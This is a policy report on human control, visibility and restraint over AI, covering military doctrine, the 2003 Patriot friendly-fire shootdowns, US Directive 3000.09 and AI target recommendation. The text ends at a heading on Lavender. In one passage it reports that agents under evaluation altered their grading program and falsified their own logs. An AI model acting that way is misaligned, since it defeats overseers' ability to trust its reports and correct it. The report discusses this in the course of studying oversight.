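# Human control, operational visibility and institutional restraint in commercial and military AI

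## What human control, visibility and restraint mean as policy goals

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, taxi companies use it to drive, and software firms give it tasks that run for hours without further instruction. The governments, commanders and managers who deploy these systems tend to promise that people will stay in control, that somebody will be able to see what the system is doing, and that the institution will hold back from uses it cannot yet justify. Officials often make these promises together, but each requires something different. Control requires people with time and authority, visibility requires instruments and records, and restraint requires a rule that an organisation will follow even when doing so costs money or slows its work.

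People control a system when they have enough understanding, time and authority to direct it and answer for what it does. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on accountability for advanced AI, points out that a power of attorney transfers control only in writing, to a named person and within limits, and that the giver can revoke it. According to the paper, control handed to an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) has none of these features today.

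Operational visibility means that an operator, supplier or regulator can know what an AI system is doing in actual use, as it happens or soon after. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of a car's speedometer, which measures speed better than the driver's senses can. For AI, the nearest equivalent is a good record. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised people to be able to reconstruct an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. They will not all need the same view. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would show users the steps with real consequences, and auditors the software versions, permissions and overrides. A person affected by an agent's action would see only that action, the stated grounds for it, the responsible provider and how to seek a remedy.

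Institutional restraint is an organisation's rule or commitment to hold back from a use, release or degree of autonomy that it could choose. A haulage firm shows similar restraint when it limits its drivers to nine hours at the wheel, even though it could keep its lorries on the road all night. The firm makes fewer deliveries because it hopes to lose fewer lorries in accidents.

### How the goals depend on one another

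If a haulage firm limits its drivers' hours, its customers can check that it keeps to the limit only if each cab carries a device that records driving time. In 2013, a British defence minister told Parliament that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". The pledge may have been sincere, but nobody outside the ministry could check it. *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British campaign group on weapons law, reports that the government did not publish its legal reviews of new weapons, kept its rules of engagement confidential, and did not commit, when asked, to telling Parliament before it deployed an autonomous weapon.

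A limit also needs somebody with the power to enforce it. A research centre at Fudan University, relaying a Reuters report of April 2026, describes a classified agreement under which Google supplies AI models to the Pentagon. Under the agreement, the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but Google has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

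Control depends on visibility even more directly, because a person cannot steer or stop a system that nobody can see. Manheim and Homewood draw this point from control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, in which a controller needs a known system and sufficient feedback. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four requirements for an overseer: enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. A clerk who reads every line of an agent's log but cannot halt the agent has visibility without control, and *Agentic process evidence* (2026) notes that EU law accordingly treats logging and human oversight as separate duties.

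Visibility can also fail when information is split among several parties. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an agent that causes trouble on the internet. The model's supplier can see the calls made to the model and the account that made them, but not what the agent did in the outside world. The authority investigating the trouble can see what the agent did, but not the calls or the account. Neither can connect the agent to an account from its own observations alone.

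Researchers at the University of York warn that human control may be illusory if the overseer's only information comes from the system being overseen. By contrast, a judge who uses software that recommends sentences can at least consult case law. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. It concludes that a separate monitoring system should write the record, never the agent.

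### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents usually describe the human role by its position relative to a loop. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) explains the loop as a general picture of a decision-making process. A person *in* the loop must approve each action, while a person *on* the loop watches the system and can stop it. When people are *out* of the loop, nobody is involved once the system has started. Human Rights Watch used this scheme to classify robotic weapons in its 2012 report *Losing Humanity*.

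The crew of a remotely piloted drone are in the loop if they must release each missile themselves. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen gives the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which protect warships from incoming missiles, as examples of weapons with a human on the loop. They search for, track and fire at anything that matches a preset profile of speed and angle of approach, while a crew member supervises and can disable them. The Harpy, Schraagen's example of a weapon with humans out of the loop, flies over an area looking for radars and dives into one that meets its criteria, with no human control after activation. Schraagen considers such weapons rare. For civilian work, Liu and Xu propose matching the human role to the risk in *Human-controllable AI* (2025). AI could decide alone in data entry and basic customer support, but people would have to supervise it in content moderation and make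 the final decision when it assists with a surgical robot.

The image of the loop describes a person's position but not what that person is able to do. Bode (2025) observes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that an operator on the loop may have only a time-limited veto, and that a human placed at the end of a process may provide only the appearance of control. Human Rights Watch had already counted some supervised weapons as effectively out of the loop because the supervision was so limited. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish, two researchers at Britain's defence laboratory, discuss "nominal" control, where the human is there mainly to satisfy a policy or to absorb the blame.

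Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and calls the human in the loop a false sense of security. It argues that nobody has made human control a standard requirement for delegating work to tools, and that adding a person can defeat the purpose of reducing mental work. This is a sound objection to treating the label "human in the loop" as a safeguard, but it leaves open whether a given operator had the time and knowledge to decide, as the definition of control requires.

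Live supervision is sometimes impossible. Boardman and McNeish give the examples of an enemy jamming communications, a missile arriving too fast for a person to respond, and there being more systems than people can watch. In such cases, people have to exercise control beforehand by limiting where, when and against what a system may act.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate on autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action) through a 2013 paper by the group Article 36. The group was responding to a 2011 British doctrine note. According to that note, letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" and would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the requirements of the laws of war. Article 36 replied that humans set some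 parameters for every weapon, so setting parameters could not by itself count as sufficient control. For each individual attack, it asked that operators have adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the likely effects, that a positive human action start the attack, and that the people responsible be accountable for the outcome. In a later briefing for members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer signals to do so.

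The phrase reached the UN talks on autonomous weapons within about a year, but its meaning became less precise. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noted in 2014 that speakers were dropping the reference to individual attacks, so the phrase could mean control over a whole weapon system or over its critical functions. Liu and Xu still find no universally accepted definition.

The most developed attempt to define meaningful human control comes from two philosophers at Delft, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary responsibility, under which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a severe phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails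 the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply both requirements to machines.

Their *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts around it. This includes how it would behave if the circumstances were different. If children were at the target, the system would have to detect them and change its behaviour as the responsible humans' reasons required; if there were none, it must not report any. A system can produce good results and still fail this condition. They cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well, but researchers found that it was looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The relevant reasons need not be the operator's. A driverless car should follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, not its passenger's interpretation of them.

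The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand its capabilities and possible effects, and also to understand that others may rightly hold him or her to account for them. No one meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but assume that the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, and it can occur even when everyone acts in good faith.

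On Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a system can in principle be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it at the moment of action, provided that people who understood it confined it to suitable conditions. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack also has meaningful control, which is why a court could convict. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they consider control necessary for acceptable use but not sufficient. Their account does not provide a measure of control, so people must judge in each setting how much responsiveness is enough and whose reasons are relevant.

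### Effective human control and operational effectiveness

Militaries also want people involved because the system may work better with them. Boardman and McNeish report a distinction that Boardman and Butcher drew in earlier work for NATO. *Meaningful* human control concerns legal and ethical obligations, while *effective* human control concerns system performance and military results.

Accountability and military effectiveness often require the same things. The NATO work describes control along six dimensions: freedom of choice, the ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. An operator who is strong on all six is easier to hold responsible and more likely to catch a wrong target before wasting a missile on it.

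Views on human control differ when human involvement takes time and adds little accuracy. Requiring a sailor to approve every shot of a Phalanx, for example, could leave too little time to save the ship. Schraagen, drawing on the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, warns that an over-strict standard, such as full awareness of the target area plus the means to abort quickly, would exclude whole classes of precision-guided weapons and might raise civilian deaths. The advocacy group Article 36 would not accept performance as the only test. In its view, the laws of war rest on human beings who weigh harm against advantage and choose to comply, so handing that judgement to a machine changes the law itself, however well the machine performs. Because the two sides disagree about what control is for, better data on accuracy could settle Schraagen's concern but would not by itself answer Article 36's.

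Operational effectiveness means how well a system achieves its user's purpose. For an army, that means hitting the intended targets quickly enough to matter, while keeping its own troop losses, civilian casualties and use of munitions at an acceptable level. Speed is especially important, and will be decisive according to an analysis from INSS, the strategic studies institute at the US National Defense University. For a company, effectiveness is the amount of acceptable work it gets for its money, counting the cost of mistakes, refunds and lawsuits. Manheim and Homewood observe that the economics of human review can make built-in limits the only viable form of control.

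Visibility costs money, but it can also bring commercial benefits that offset part of the cost. *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025), written for businesses that sell the services of AI agents, calls for records of tasks and running times so that sellers can bill accurately. It also calls for administrators to be able to pause or end an agent's work at any moment. *Who Can Say No?* argues that a company that keeps good records can deploy fast because it can defend every decision. That is plausible, but the paper presents no measurements to support it.

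### Load, bias and two formulas

*Supervisory load* is the number of decisions or systems that one person must oversee in a given time. It rises when an organisation buys more machines or cuts staff, even if the oversight rules stay the same.

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bode notes that it grows under the pressure and stress typical of war. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that automation bias and short decision windows together turn on-the-loop supervision into rubber-stamping.

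Simple arithmetic shows what a promise of human review amounts to. The first formula gives the time available:

Review time per decision = reviewers × working time ÷ decisions

In an invented example, five reviewers each work eight hours (480 minutes) a day, and the machine produces 1,200 decisions a day. Each decision gets at most 5 × 480 ÷ 1,200 = 2 minutes of review, since reviewers take breaks and decisions arrive in bursts. If the machine's output rises to 4,800 decisions a day with the same staff, the maximum falls to 30 seconds. Keeping it at two minutes would require twenty reviewers.

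The second formula counts the mistakes that survive review:

Errors that get through = decisions × machine's error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time and that reviewers with two minutes per decision miss one error in five. Of 1,200 decisions, 60 are wrong and 12 of those errors get through. With 4,800 decisions, the machine makes 240 errors, and if hurried reviewers miss half of them, 120 get through. Output has grown fourfold and uncaught errors tenfold, even though a human reviews every decision in both cases. Getting back to 12 uncaught errors at that pace would require cutting the machine's error rate from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

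The second formula omits correct outputs that reviewers wrongly reject, so it somewhat overstates the benefit of human review. It does show where each policy goal applies. Restraint can cap the number of decisions or exclude tasks on which the machine errs often. Control, if it is real, lowers the share of errors that reviewers miss, which experiments on human overseers try to measure. Visibility provides the data for the formula. A manager can easily count staff and decisions, but to find the error rate and the missed share, someone must recheck a sample of cases and establish what was true. This is easier for a bank, which can reopen a loan file, than for an army, which may never find out who was inside a building it destroyed.

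## The US rule on human judgment in weapons, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

When an army shoots down one of its own side's aircraft, it finds out what it hit. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system destroyed two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people aboard. Nine years later, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) issued Directive 3000.09, a general rule on autonomy in weapons. The shootdowns are a fair test of the rule because they came before it and the investigations of them are partly public.

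### The two shootdowns

A Patriot battery has a radar, missile launchers and a control van where two people run engagements. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that the Army fielded Patriot in the early 1980s against aircraft but had used it mainly against ballistic missiles since the Gulf War of 1991. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in Iraq in 2003, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

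Patriot performed well in its main role. The coalition deployed about 60 fire units, which engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths.

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March local time. It had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the public summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a radar symbol indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried it using identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a friendly aircraft's transponder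 should automatically answer a coded signal. They fired after receiving no answer.

The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad. Programmers had based them on the many types available worldwide, when they could have used the much narrower set that Iraq was known to have. A Tornado descending towards its base met these criteria.

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Hawley gives less than ten seconds for the same decision. The British figure deserves more weight because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from personnel of both countries, while Hawley mentions the shorter time only in passing. Even a minute is little time for people who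 believe a missile is about to hit them.

A Patriot battery shot down the Navy jet in April, after the system classified it as a ballistic missile. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre mistook it for an incoming Iraqi missile. The Defense Science Board also records a third incident, in which a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

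US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had acted in "perceived self-defense" and had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Investigators found no negligence, according to a military news release, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004).

### The missing identification data

Several safeguards could have corrected the computer's mistake about the Tornado, but all of them failed that night. The aircraft's encrypted transponder mode, Mode 4, passed a check before engine start, but there is no firm evidence that it responded to any query during the mission. The inquiry thought the most likely cause was a power failure. Some such failures triggered no cockpit warning, so the airmen could not know that they needed to follow the procedures for a lost transponder.

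Every coalition aircraft in Iraq used a simpler, unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry believed this may have made the codes harder to obtain. The missing equipment also left the crew without a wider picture of the airspace, which the inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Planners had also written the return routes without taking account of where the Patriot batteries were.

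The transponder problem went well beyond one aircraft. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed "very poorly" in the campaign and that many training exercises had already exposed the weakness. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. They also found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships did not share and match radar tracks the way people tended to assume, which could leave a Patriot battery "very much alone".

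### Why the threat required automation and weakened supervision

Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army trained its operators to trust the software. The Board accepted that defending against heavy missile attacks would require such a design. When many missiles arrive together, two people in a van cannot identify each radar track and still fire in time.

In 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every missile it engaged. With so many friendly flights, a system can be very accurate and still dangerous. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but US Patriot units fired on only eleven targets during the war, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were friendly. The one-in-20,000 figure is rough,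 since some flights never came near a Patriot radar and others passed several. The Board estimated that Patriot units might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and noted that with so many observations even a very unlikely failure would eventually happen.

The crews needed to catch that rare failure, but the Army had trained them for something else. According to the British inquiry, they learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised on generic threats instead of learning to spot false alarms. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had eroded some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

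According to Hawley, the causes began earlier, when designers automated one function after another without working out what was left for the operators or whether people could reasonably be expected to do it. Operators gradually went from working the system to supervising it, but their training still consisted largely of drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in the key posts. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers did not fully correct the fault, and crew training did not cover it. The general who commissioned the study complained of operators' "absolute trust in automation", a clear case of automation bias. Hawley warns against blaming the crews, who did what the Army had taught them to do.

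Both shootdowns had people in the loop. A crew decided to fire at the Tornado, and operators in three places misjudged the F/A-18. Adding approvers helps little if they all rely on the same classification, which is the problem the York researchers described.

The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control through new software, displays and training. It expected operators to face missiles and aircraft at the same time in future wars, which would make the old approach even riskier. The Army then tested new Patriot software and a larger battalion-level coordination centre, which would take over firing decisions from the two-person van. Hawley's team watched units prepare for the test in 2005 and 2006. The units completed their training events without reaching the required performance. During the test, simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead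 to them, were still far too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more skill to use the new software than the current training standard gave them. Real control over Patriot would therefore require training time and experienced people as well as a software upgrade.

In December 2024, the Navy made a similar mistake with a different weapon. During a Houthi attack on a US carrier group, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook a Navy F/A-18 for an anti-ship cruise missile and fired on it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The case is weaker evidence about automation because the Navy's investigation found a chain of problems, but it shows that telling friendly aircraft from missiles during an attack is still difficult.

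### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense first issued its directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a longer version of the same name in January 2023. The directive governs the design, purchase, testing and use of weapons with autonomous functions. It excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

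The rule's central sentence requires designers to make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Because this judgment concerns the use of force in general, it need not mean approving each shot. A commander can exercise it by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on, and against which targets.

The directive therefore sets out how autonomous weapons can gain approval, without banning them or requiring a human in the loop.

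A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only targets that an operator has selected. The software may find and track the targets, rank them and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a certain model.

The testing requirements apply to both types. Before use, a weapon must undergo realistic trials against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, and testers must look for unexpected behaviour. The trials must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends. If it cannot, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Testers must confirm that programmers can quickly retrain an AI component on new data. After the initial operational tests, the department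 must test later software changes for damage to safety features, and the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the weapon's operating environment that call for new trials. Operators need displays they can readily understand, clear information on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The department accepts some risk. The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, not as holding fire altogether.

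### Senior review, exemptions and the waiver

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before operational use. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer, take part both times. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before operational use. A working group of officials, lawyers and testers supports these officials.

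At the first point, they check the design and plans, including whether the weapon's design and intended use account for the risk to people and things that are not targets, and they require a preliminary legal review. By the second, tests must have shown that trained people can use the weapon with judgment and within the law, and that programmers can correct bad behaviour fast enough. Monitoring must also be in place, and lawyers must have completed their review. An approved weapon must go through the process again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment change substantially.

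Four groups of weapons skip the senior review and go through ordinary procurement channels:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only objects, and not people, as targets;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again against objects only;
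- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming their electronics.

The 2023 version added the third exemption and extended the second to networked defence in which the weapon is away from the site it protects. But the department's procurement guidance must now require officials to document why a weapon falls under an exemption.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The 2012 version let the Deputy Secretary waive everything on the reviewers' checklist except the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but this matters less than it seems because a separate paragraph, which the waiver does not cover, still requires the armed services to review the legality of every weapon they buy or modify. The waiver does not cover the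 testing rules either. In an urgent case, the department can therefore skip the step at which three senior officials from different parts of the department must all agree.

### Patriot under the directive

The Tornado shootdown meets the directive's definition of an unintended engagement, which is the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Yet Patriot would probably have been exempt from the senior review. It can run largely on automatic, so it does not qualify as purely semi-autonomous, but the second exemption is for supervised weapons like it that defend people on the ground against sudden missile attack. Because that exemption depends on intended use, a weapon meant for missiles keeps it even if its software can mistake a crewed jet for a missile.

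The directive's testing and training duties would have applied to Patriot. A realistic trial for Iraq in 2003 would have included many friendly aircraft, some with failed transponders, and crews would have had to learn the software's weaknesses. If the Army had taken these duties seriously, it might well have narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as a missile, or taught crews to doubt a single missile symbol with no launch report to support it. But according to Hawley, tests had already exposed the misclassification fault and the Army had not acted on the results. The directive also lets each service certify its own operators for exempt weapons, so the Army would have certified Patriot crews even though its own training had failed.

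Much of what went wrong in Kuwait lay outside the weapon. Reviewing Patriot's design would not have fixed the Tornado's power supply, provided the missing communications equipment or changed the return route. The directive requires commanders to use such weapons with "appropriate care" and in keeping with their testing and training, but it does not cover those matters in any more detail.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

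The directive never defines an appropriate level of judgment. In its *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), Human Rights Watch welcomes the recognition that human judgment has value, but objects that the department missed its chance to clear up an ambiguity in the 2012 text. It adds that the directive makes it easier for the United States to continue developing and buying autonomous weapons. The Arms Control Association also criticizes the missing definition. In *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad, or police and border forces.

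The US government left the word "appropriate" vague on purpose. In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it called the word a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon, the type of warfare, the situation and even between functions of the same weapon. The Patriot shootdowns support this argument. Over Kuwait in 2003, there were thousands of friendly flights for each hostile missile, so a crew should have questioned every alarm. In a barrage of missiles, the same caution could get the people they were protecting killed, so a fixed rule written for either situation would fail in the other.

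Flexibility is a drawback, though, when outsiders cannot see how officials use it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said the directive lets the department develop autonomous weapons safely, responsibly and lawfully if it needs them, but would not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore cannot learn what level of judgment the reviewers found appropriate for a given system. Human Rights Watch's objection is strongest here. If the decisions were published, a flexible standard would acquire a meaning over time, much as "reasonable care" has in the courts.

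The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and the working group. Experts told Breaking Defense that these additions made the review easier for weapons developers to follow without imposing major new limits on them.

### An order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, review it every year after that, and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, and it remains unclear whether the department has issued a new text. The order came five months after the department told AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, that earlier policy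 was a sign that the department would reassess its existing restraints.

Friendly fire soon came up again in a June letter from Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona. The letter asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a body within the department, had staff dedicated to limiting civilian harm. A summary from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) lists further questions, including how the new directive would protect US troops from their own autonomous systems, and whether the department had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident to turn a host country against American bases. Vincent (2026), in *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, reports that the letter also covered targets that software recommends to people. The directive is a poor fit for such software because it treats a weapon as semi-autonomous as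 long as an operator chooses the target, however little thought the operator gives the choice.

That boundary is one reason definitions matter so much to the rewrite. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means and argues for updating the existing terms instead of replacing them. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when its seeker switches on. The same missile begins to look autonomous if it is fired into a crowded area, where it might pick among several vehicles. A looser definition of operator selection could exempt many weapons from the senior review without changing the review procedure.

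Congress has addressed the subject in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the act for fiscal year 2026 created a steering committee of senior officials on advanced AI and called for a standard way to assess the AI models the department uses. The institute also notes autonomous-weapons provisions in the drafts for 2027. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a June 2026 draft that would write some of the directive's testing rules into law. The draft would require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and to share details of its safety testing with Congress. It also refers to human judgment but, like the directive, does not say what that judgment would involve.

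The reporting duty may be the more useful half. It would at last let legislators compare failures with the department's own test results, and because the duty would be statutory, a future secretary could not drop it by reissuing a directive. However, committee drafts often change before they become law.

### Faster approval for counter-drone weapons

While the rewrite was pending, the department moved to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons that protect bases, critical infrastructure and other sites in the United States. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September and the department released on 2 October. Officials who review requests for these systems must now treat delay as an operational risk. The memorandum orders quicker access to radio frequencies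 and a single department-wide process for software security approval, which should take days or weeks instead of months for systems that have already passed testing. A counter-drone task force, JIATF-401, will keep a shared store of technical data and hazard assessments for use in weapon safety reviews.

Much of this keeps the checks and cuts the waiting between them. If one base has already established a jammer's hazards, a second base with similar surroundings gains little by starting again.

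The department issued a corrected copy of the memorandum, dated 5 November. It requires officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). A refusal therefore creates a record that senior officials can question, but the provisions Vincent describes require no similar record when an approval turns out badly. This is bound to push reviewers towards approval, though nobody has measured by how much.

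The corrections concern legal support. The new copy deletes a line about a fielding review that a deputy general counsel, a senior department lawyer, would have helped to coordinate. The legal review remains, and completed reviews now go to the general counsel's office through the task force's own legal adviser. Vincent reports no explanation from the Pentagon. A footnote describes the change as the removal of references to the deputy general counsel's post, so the deletion may correct office arrangements without ending the fielding review.

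As Vincent reports them, neither version repeals the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Many counter-drone weapons would have been exempt from that review anyway. Because drones are objects, a supervised gun that defends a staffed base against a swarm falls under the same exemption as Patriot, and a jammer falls under the exemption for non-lethal force. These weapons are therefore restrained mostly by ordinary safety, legal and software approvals, which the memorandum speeds up.

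In return, the department expects protection that arrives in time. Hegseth calls small uncrewed systems the defining threat of the age and writes that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay the defence against them. Drones have repeatedly flown over US bases without permission, so waiting carries a real risk. It is hard to judge whether faster protection justifies less review, because the department has not published figures for how many incursions a faster approval would have stopped or how many faults reviewers used to catch under the slower process.

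### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced the larger reorganisation on 30 September 2026. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes the new body as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces in a region or a field of warfare. The command would put the department's scattered drone programmes under one four-star officer and have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the Army's or Navy's powers to train people and buy equipment.

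The planning team, Project Agincourt, set its deadlines in a memorandum of 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the team was to consult Congress on the command's powers by the end of December and that the department would send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The command should reach initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. A new combatant command like this needs legislation, but the team's leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

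The command's stated mission is to build and sustain cheap uncrewed systems quickly and at scale, and to win "the cost exchange", so that destroying a drone costs the enemy more than building it costs the United States. The plan as Vincent reports it removes no step from the weapons review, but it does bring buyer and user closer together. Under the 2023 directive, the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies test weapons, certify operators and submit systems for senior approval, while the other combatant commands must use weapons within the limits of that testing and approval. A command that does both would supply evidence about weapons that it also wants to field in large numbers. The directive already applies to the whole department, but Special Operations Command is the only combatant command it lists among those that must test and certify, so the rewrite would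 have to add the new one.

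## Human approval of targets proposed by AI in Gaza and Iran

Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, but much of the AI that armed forces have used in Gaza and Iran helps staff choose targets before they choose weapons. These decision-support systems propose or rank targets and leave the formal decision to a person. The Israeli military and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, both say that people decide. Most critics accept that somebody gave approval, but doubt that the person had enough time or information for the approval to be meaningful.

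### From data to strike order

The main American system is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) explains that Maven identifies potential targets by analysing intelligence reports and data from satellites, drones, radars and other sensors. For example, a satellite image might show launch vehicles beside a warehouse, and an intelligence report might link the warehouse's owner to a missile unit. Software that combines the two can list the warehouse as a potential target in seconds.

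Defense One (2026) describes the staff work that turns candidate targets into attacks. A "weaponeer" matches targets with available munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. The Strategy and Plans Directorate converts the target database into a war plan, which Operations uses to write air tasking orders for the units that carry out the strikes. Maven shortens at least some of these stages. Department policy still requires people to select every target.

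Checking a target properly includes corroborating its entry on the list with other intelligence, examining the target and any civilians there as close to real time as possible, and estimating the risk of civilian casualties, according to a description quoted by The Intercept (2026). According to *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer, intelligence officers who use older data from the Defense Intelligence Agency should update and verify it with material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery.

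Rules on autonomous weapons can fail to cover AI that proposes targets, because the software does not fire weapons and a person formally chooses each target. For example, the senior review under Directive 3000.09 would not cover an ordinary cruise missile flying to coordinates that a person had approved, even if AI had proposed them.

The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions to verify that a target is military, whatever tools they use. But what counts as "feasible" depends on the circumstances, and no treaty sets a minimum time for reviewing each target.

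### What +972 Magazine reported about Lavender

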